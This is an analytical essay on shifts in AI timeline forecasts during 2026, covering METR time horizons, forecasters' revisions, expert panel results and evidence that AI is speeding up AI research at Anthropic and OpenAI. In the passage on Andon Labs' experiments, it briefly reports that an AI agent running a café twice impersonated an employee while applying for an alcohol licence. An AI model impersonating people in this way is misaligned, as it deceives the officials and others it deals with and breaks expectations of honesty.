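In the first months of 2026, forecasters who had moved their dates later during 2025 began moving them earlier again, mainly because a series of coding agents finished much longer tasks than the forecasters had expected. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In May, METR added a preview of Mythos, a larger Anthropic model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Less than three weeks earlier, the best 80% horizon had been an hour and a half.

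### Measurements at the edge of the task set

These numbers became less certain as they grew. METR's first 95% interval for Opus 4.5 extended past 20 hours, and METR doubted the upper end but had too few long tasks to rule it out. A reader commenting on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon*, a post about that first estimate, noted that the model succeeded on about a quarter of tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen, which is odd if longer tasks are harder. Using the larger task set of January 2026, METR lowered the top of the interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

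METR lost that gain when it measured Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end was close to its estimate for Opus 4.5. Replying to a critical article, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR agreed that the tasks could not measure Opus 4.6 accurately, but said that differences between models were generally still significant.

METR posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours when it added Mythos. The model's 80% horizon was still below 16 hours, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves can double the 80% horizons of recent models. Forecasters therefore had good evidence that agents had improved quickly since November, but poor evidence of how capable they had become.

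### Who changed their forecasts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (January) | Over 100 hours (March) |
| Greenblatt | Chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% (March) |
| Kokotajlo | Median for the Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April) |
| Lifland | Median for the Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April) |

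In January Cotra extended the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent faster growth was real. She gave only a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By 5 March she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She looked at the tasks themselves rather than taking the estimate of twelve hours literally. METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months.

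At METR's doubling time of 131 days, twelve hours in February would become 60 to 70 hours by the end of December. Cotra's new guess of over 100 hours would therefore require faster growth or a higher starting point. She thought METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to check her guess.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging between several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always needs dividing. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring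 difficulty by how long a large team would need instead.

Her argument would justify lowering the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo did lower his requirement, from three years to one, but AI Futures Project says he did so because he found Opus 4.6 impressive. He and Lifland also switched to METR's new task set and added the newest models. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

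A rough calculation separates the two changes in Kokotajlo's case. It starts from the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours that the best measured model had in April 2026 and keeps the doubling time constant:

- A three-year horizon is 6,000 working hours, or 12 doublings away. At 5.5 months each, these take 66 months, which leads to late 2031.
- At 4 months each, the same 12 doublings take 48 months, which leads to spring 2030.
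- A one-year horizon is only 10.4 doublings away. At 4 months each, these take about 42 months, which leads to autumn 2029.

The full model gives earlier dates because it also allows for doublings getting easier and AI speeding up research. But about three-quarters of the change comes from the doubling time, which is based on data, and the rest comes from a judgement about one model. The AI Futures Project also mentioned that revenue from Anthropic's coding agent had passed $2.5 billion a year and that researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner, though it gave the researchers' views little weight.

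Other forecasters moved by similar amounts. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, shortened his timeline by about a year and thought this fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely. He had been surprised by how soon useful agents arrived and how fast AI companies' revenue grew. He did not count METR's trend as a reason, because horizons had kept doubling every four months, as he expected. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, who wrote in March that AI was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines and that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends".

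### Tasks that agents can check for themselves

Greenblatt gave the most detailed account of what had surprised him in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He puts the chance of full automation at perhaps 26%. He gives 30% for a slightly weaker milestone, at which a company would be better off firing all its AI research staff than going back to the AI of 2020.

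Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's coding model of the same period had both beaten his expectations. He did not revise them much then, because an occasional large jump is normal, but Opus 4.6 beat them again. He had also tested agents on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, with one or two hours of written guidance at the start and occasional reminders. The code was low quality, but one of the programs matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects.

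The agents managed this because they could check their own results. An agent writes a large set of tests, then keeps changing its program and rerunning them as long as the results improve. A bad decision does little harm, since a later test usually exposes it. Greenblatt estimated that on such tasks that need no new ideas, the 50% horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, where he had expected four times. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's.

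Most AI research doesn't work this way, because experiments are expensive and someone has to choose good ones. When Greenblatt gave agents a hard research problem, they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, and they mostly adjusted details instead of finding better ideas. He thinks agents' judgement is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. He still doubled his probability, because the results suggested that AI in general was further along than he had thought, and because horizons on self-checking tasks had begun to grow faster than exponentially, which he had expected to happen later. His median for the weaker milestone was early 2031, about a year after Cotra's for a comparable one.

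### Whether progress accelerated

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI was improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines about 40 benchmarks.
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale.
- An index of several mathematics tests.
- An index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

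To combine tests of different difficulty, Epoch AI gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a slope a. The probability of a correct answer is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. With a slope of 1, a model two points above the difficulty has an 88% chance. Epoch AI chooses the values that best match all the recorded answers, so an old model and a new one get comparable scores even if they took different tests.

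Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so the team tested the curves on later data left out of the fit. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and checked the predictions for the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the test.

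Across the first three measures, two straight lines made the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models such as o1. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single line did best, with no sign of a break.

The break dates from late 2024, so the analysis does not show that progress was faster in 2026 than in 2025. Forecasters who still used a seven-month doubling time had reason to change their forecasts, but those who had already adopted METR's faster trend had little reason to do so again. The analysis also does not settle whether progress will keep accelerating, because several upward-bending curves predicted individual measures almost as well. With Mythos, Anthropic's own version of the index rose by six months' worth of progress in three months, but Wiblin notes that the pace returned to normal over the next two.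 He attributes the jump to the model's unusual size.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Companies have concentrated reinforcement learning on these subjects, and progress in them may not carry over to work that can't be scored automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test with tight limits that recent training has not targeted, which suggests that the gains may not even extend to all programming. This evidence is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models and could have missed an acceleration.

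### From time horizons to coding speed

In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to rely most on the trend in coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at a leading company. Forecasters could not agree on how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs or on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and either assumption can move the forecast date by years. Kokotajlo had already wanted to use the coding uplift trend in 2025.

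In its simple form, the method assumes that the gain from AI, or uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate. If U is the uplift now, V is the uplift at the Automated Coder and T is the doubling time, the wait is:

T × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's figure, adds less than four months. This is a real improvement on time horizons. The other two inputs matter more:

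| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The lower values of uplift come from METR's second trial with developers, which METR considers biased downwards. The faster doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift. Their answers rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

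These surveys are weak evidence. The September figure is a median among people selected because they used Anthropic's coding agent heavily, while the April figure is a geometric mean. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The AI Futures Project answers that a constant bias would not change the growth rate. That is broadly right, but employees may exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic.

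The project added a third method, which extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, which takes about a year at the current pace, though the forecasters expected growth to slow. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods. They said they had tried to choose them before seeing the results, but that Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his uplift settings.

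Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. Lifland still forecast a later date for the Automated Coder than the model did, to allow for mistakes nobody had found. Brendan Halstead, the third author, lowered the model's probability for January 2030 from 70% to 60% for similar reasons.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of these forecasters know one another and read the same evidence. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much broader. It started in June 2025 with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants answer new questions each month and explain their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue the panel until 2028.

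The panel's main finding in 2025 was that the experts disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry did not expect noticeably faster progress than the others. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

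Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, in its eighth wave, the panel repeated a question from the first. It asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the averages changed as follows:

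| Group | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These changes are small, given that some specialists doubled their near-term probabilities over the same nine months. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which nearly closed the gap between the two groups.

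They also expected AGI slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 compared with 2050 for the experts. Both medians assume that AGI comes before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute had not previously published an AGI date for comparison, so the panel's results do not show whether the experts' 2050 was a revision.

The panel's answers about time horizons suggest why its dates are late. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, almost exactly what METR's old seven-month doubling time implies. A four-month doubling time gives more than six hours. Mythos reached 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The median expert also expected 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028, although even a seven-month doubling time would take the 80% horizon to eight hours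 in 2027. Either the experts expected the trend to slow sharply, or they had not worked out what it implied.

### Questions about what panellists will later say

In November 2025, critics objected to one of the panel's most widely quoted results. The panellists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

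That is a forecast of a vote, and different beliefs can produce the same answer. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects everyone on the panel to choose it if it happens and no one to choose it otherwise. Her average forecast for the vote is 23%. Another expert gives it only a 5% chance, but expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. His average is (5% × 80%) + (95% × 20%), which is also 23%. Some panellists probably answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is, and at least one superforecaster has said that he did.

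The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. It argued that nobody can objectively score whether progress was "rapid", but a later vote gives a definite result that researchers can use to reward accuracy. Critics replied that it should have asked both questions, which would have taken little extra effort.

They also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including that AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute replied that people who expected less could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match. The objection is weaker now, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours within three months, although on tidier tasks than most freelance work.

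The AGI question has a milder version of the voting problem. Respondents estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year when this will happen. Their answers are easier to interpret because they give a probability. But someone who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks the panel will take three years to accept it should answer 2048.

### How near-term forecasts can shorten while the median stays near 2050

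A median responds weakly to new evidence about an early arrival as long as most of the probability is elsewhere. Imagine a panellist who sees two routes to AGI. On the fast route, coding agents soon automate AI research, and AGI arrives by 2035. On the slow route, it needs further discoveries and has a 2.5% chance of arriving in each year from 2035 to 2075. The median depends on how likely she thinks the fast route is:

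| Chance of the fast route | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2053 |
| 20% | 2050 |
| 40% | 2042 |
| 50% | 2035 |

If good results from agents double her probability of the fast route from 10% to 20%, her median moves only three years earlier. Another doubling, to 40%, moves it eight years earlier, and a rise to 50% moves it another seven. A panel's median can therefore still be near 2050 after its estimated chance of AGI in the next decade has risen a lot, and the median could then fall quickly if the evidence continued in the same direction. The early part of the distribution is more useful than the median for planning the next ten years.

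The gap between two medians is also longer than the wait people expect between the milestones. Greenblatt's medians for automating AI research and for AI that beats top experts at everything are about 3.5 years apart, but if the first happens before 2035, he expects the second about 1.75 years later. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and together these chances push the later median back. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 for an Automated Coder and the panel's forecast of 2050 for AGI therefore don't imply that anyone expects 22 years between the two.

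The probability given to the slow route depends mainly on whether progress in coding carries over to messier work, and in early 2026 the evidence for that was much weaker than the evidence of progress in coding itself. Wiblin reports that on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, AI graders preferred Claude Fable 5's answers to those of experienced professionals more than 95% of the time. But on a new test of month-long projects with thousands of disorganised files, the model met every requirement only about 3% of the time.

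The company Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it twice impersonated an employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop lost $30,000 in about three months, mostly on rent. Many new cafés run by people also fail, and earlier agents could not have opened one. Wiblin could find no measure of whether AI was improving faster on tidy work or on messy work, and said he would treat a profit at either business as a strong reason to expect AGI sooner.

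## September to December 2026: AI that speeds up AI research

Every forecast of a sudden acceleration depends on AI speeding up AI research. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had only two sources for judging how much it was doing so: METR's trials with programmers, and surveys in which AI companies' employees rated their own productivity. Then OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish more detailed figures about their own research.

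OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company met its September target for an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company estimated its agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

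In September, Anthropic published a chart that sorted its research and development tasks by how much its model Claude had automated them. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures measure how much work agents do. A company could hand most of its tasks to agents without improving its models any faster, for example if its researchers lack the chips to test all the extra ideas. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity.

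### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

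The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

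The result depends on which models are included. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look steeper, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

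Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that conclusion much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

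Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic did this because the details were confidential and could help its rivals progress faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The 80% therefore deserves less confidence than the 1.9, which has a published method and a range.

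Anthropic had an interest in how the results looked. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that, during the assessment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down. A finding of rapid progress suited both the share sale and the call for a slowdown. METR, which is funded by donations, had no such interest.

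### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.)

- Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms have to supply the whole gain. If each normally supplies half of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
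- To find better algorithms, a company needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace grows with the square root of each. With experiments on their old trend, a threefold pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times.
- Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so they need more and more labour to stay at the faster pace. This brings Cotra's estimate of the present speed-up to about tenfold, though she is very unsure of it.

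A tenfold speed-up here is worth much more than ten times as many staff, because a large team spends time coordinating and often has to finish one step before starting the next. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold in informal polls on the office chat system.

The match with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it looks. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its first trial with developers had shown that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling and works out what that would require, so it can't show that AI was the cause.

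Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought the company already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

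### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to update its forecast dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly this figure.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new estimate was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose authors had spent most of 2025 moving their dates later.

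The group then estimated when a company would have a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that the company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. Most of the group's methods extrapolate from a trend.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
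| Extend the speed-up that employees report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that AI can improve itself ever faster without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

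The two dates for ECI points come from different assumptions about how much AI was helping a year ago. If employees' reports are accurate, AI was helping then and its contribution has grown more gradually, which gives December. If AI made no meaningful difference then, all of the growth happened in the past year, which gives July.

The earliest date, February 2027, is the hardest to trust. To get it, the group ran its existing model many times with different settings, threw out every run that didn't match METR's estimate and checked when the remaining runs reached the milestone. This method treats METR's estimate as an unlikely outcome of a correct model. But the model gave that estimate less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong, and the error could also affect its later predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error and reached no strong conclusion. When they also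 required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A year earlier, Lifland's median for a very similar milestone was 2035.

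The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This assumption mattered more than in earlier forecasts because the head of a leading company was now asking for a slowdown and the group itself was calling for a pause.

The six methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, because most begin with Anthropic's figures or METR's interpretation of them. At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and crediting AI with 80% of the gain leaves a speed-up of 1.24. That would hardly have surprised Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, but a figure of 1.9 would have surprised him greatly. The case for moving a forecast by years therefore depends on where the true figure lies within a range that METR considers wide.

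Some forecasters had less reason to change their forecasts. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz made only minor changes in November because he had already made larger ones.

Nobody knows whether researchers in general changed their forecasts too, because the responses to the latest AI Impacts survey and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast for AGI both came before METR's assessment.

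### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with its conclusions. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic may have sped up partly because it used more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not this explanation. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its usual trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any extra help from AI.

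A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so Tadepalli expects the extra experiments to contribute roughly as much to the acceleration as AI's help does. The distinction would matter for forecasts about later dates even if the company bought the chips because AI was useful, because a company can copy a better AI researcher almost at once but can't keep multiplying its chips faster than factories make them.

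Tadepalli also finds the reported speed-ups implausible. In the earlier explainer, getting close to METR's result took a sevenfold speed-up of researchers. In Greenblatt's model, that is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers. If the speed-up were real, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree.

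OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, either answer implies that the newer models make researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%.

That comparison probably understates AI's total contribution. GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, so the answers leave out its contribution, and OpenAI's staff may benefit less than Anthropic's. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up was higher than 1.3, though not nearly as high as 7. The question is still better than asking people how many times faster AI makes them, because they have to consider what they would give up. Someone who finishes one job in a fifth of the usual time may report a fivefold speed-up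 without counting the work that AI sped up less.

Google's recent results also count against the view that AI's help now decides who makes progress. Many observers, including Tadepalli, thought Google had fallen behind and had weaker internal models than OpenAI and Anthropic. But its latest Gemini models largely caught up on public benchmarks, and its own figures on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. This is only modest evidence, because Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

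### Full automation and what comes after it

METR's assessment is about AI research, and Tadepalli points out that it provides no evidence about the later step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. People who expect AGI late often think this step will be slow because AI would need data and experience from work outside AI companies. METR's findings give them no reason to change that view.

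Davidson's 2023 model accounted for AI helping to develop its successors. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he substantially changes his view of when AI will fully automate AI research, because AI is both better at this research and improving faster than he had realised. He only moderately changes his estimate of the probability that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

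Without more chips, progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Davidson divides this loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply about each.

The first link is how much extra research labour a better model provides. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in ECI produced a large increase in useful labour.

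The second is how much that labour achieves when computing power doesn't grow any faster. Some economists had argued that a shortage of compute would cancel nearly all of the gain. Davidson thinks a twofold acceleration rules out the strongest version of that view. Tadepalli's point about experiments weakens this argument, because compute for experiments may have grown faster too. Davidson accepts that a shortage could slow progress later, because some algorithms may only work, or only be discovered, in larger training runs that have to wait for more chips.

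The third link is how much models improve when total research effort increases. Reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier for a while, so Davidson considers this link slightly stronger too. Some people doubt that AI caused the acceleration. Davidson replies that if progress doubled without much help from AI, then ordinary research must be producing larger improvements than they thought, and AI will benefit from that once it does the research.

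Davidson concludes that progress after full automation "could go either way" and is less confident than the AI Futures Project that it will accelerate. Even without a runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. A forecaster who agrees with him would move the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher much earlier, but would give a wide range for how long AGI would take after that.

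### METR's harder tasks

On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of harder tasks, all of which have answers that can be checked. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks. Models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation. They did less well on work that called for judgement and that a program could not easily score, but they were improving there too.

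The doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. It confirms that the fast trend of the reasoning models continued, but does not by itself show a new acceleration. The evidence that progress sped up again during 2026 comes mainly from Anthropic's index.

The 27-hour figure is also hard to compare with earlier measurements because the new tasks are harder. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours on the old tasks in February. Plotting both figures on one graph could make it look as if growth had slowed sharply.

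### Benchmarks compared with work inside the companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post under that title, gave figures for real tasks that OpenAI's researchers had handed to agents. Without further help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Some researchers were nevertheless using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

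A success rate of 46% at around three hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argues that this kind of gap makes the best-known charts of AI progress wrong. He had already set out the case against a runaway acceleration in September, in Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

Naam compares horizons at 80% success. He estimates the horizon of each company's model from its ECI score, using the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons. The estimated horizon is 33 times the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the same method gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's.

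Naam's addendum answers three objections from critics, one of which is that ECI may be the wrong index. METR's own measurements allow a rough check without ECI. METR's 50% horizons have usually been four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours suggests an 80% horizon of between four and a half and seven hours. That is still 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The choice of index therefore does not explain the 33-fold gap, but it probably does inflate the figure of 133, since 26.7 hours is several times what METR's new tasks suggest.

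Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41 either, because Naam calculated them for those two companies' own models. Such a lead would matter more for forecasts, because slow progress at other companies does not delay the first one to automate its research. METR found faster recent growth in Anthropic's models than in those of all developers together. Anthropic has not published comparable figures for its own tasks, which Naam considers irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

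The third objection is stronger. Researchers sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete, such as making a wrong idea work. METR removes such tasks from its set when it finds them. These tasks can have a very large effect on an 80% horizon, as a made-up example shows.

If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI are impossible, whatever their length, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. If its success on the possible tasks follows METR's usual curve with a slope of 1, and it completes 46% of all three-hour tasks, its 80% horizon would be about 13 minutes, almost exactly the figure that Naam's ratios imply. Without the impossible tasks, the same agent's 80% horizon would be about 53 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to seven- or eightfold. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

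The 15% figure is only illustrative, but it shows why a comparison at 50% success is safer. At 50%, the impossible tasks shorten the horizon by less than a third, and the gap stays at around tenfold. Much of that gap could come from differences in who is timed. METR found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own employees on the same problems. If OpenAI measures a task by how long it takes one of its own researchers, and METR by how long it takes a newcomer, their measurements should differ by about this much.

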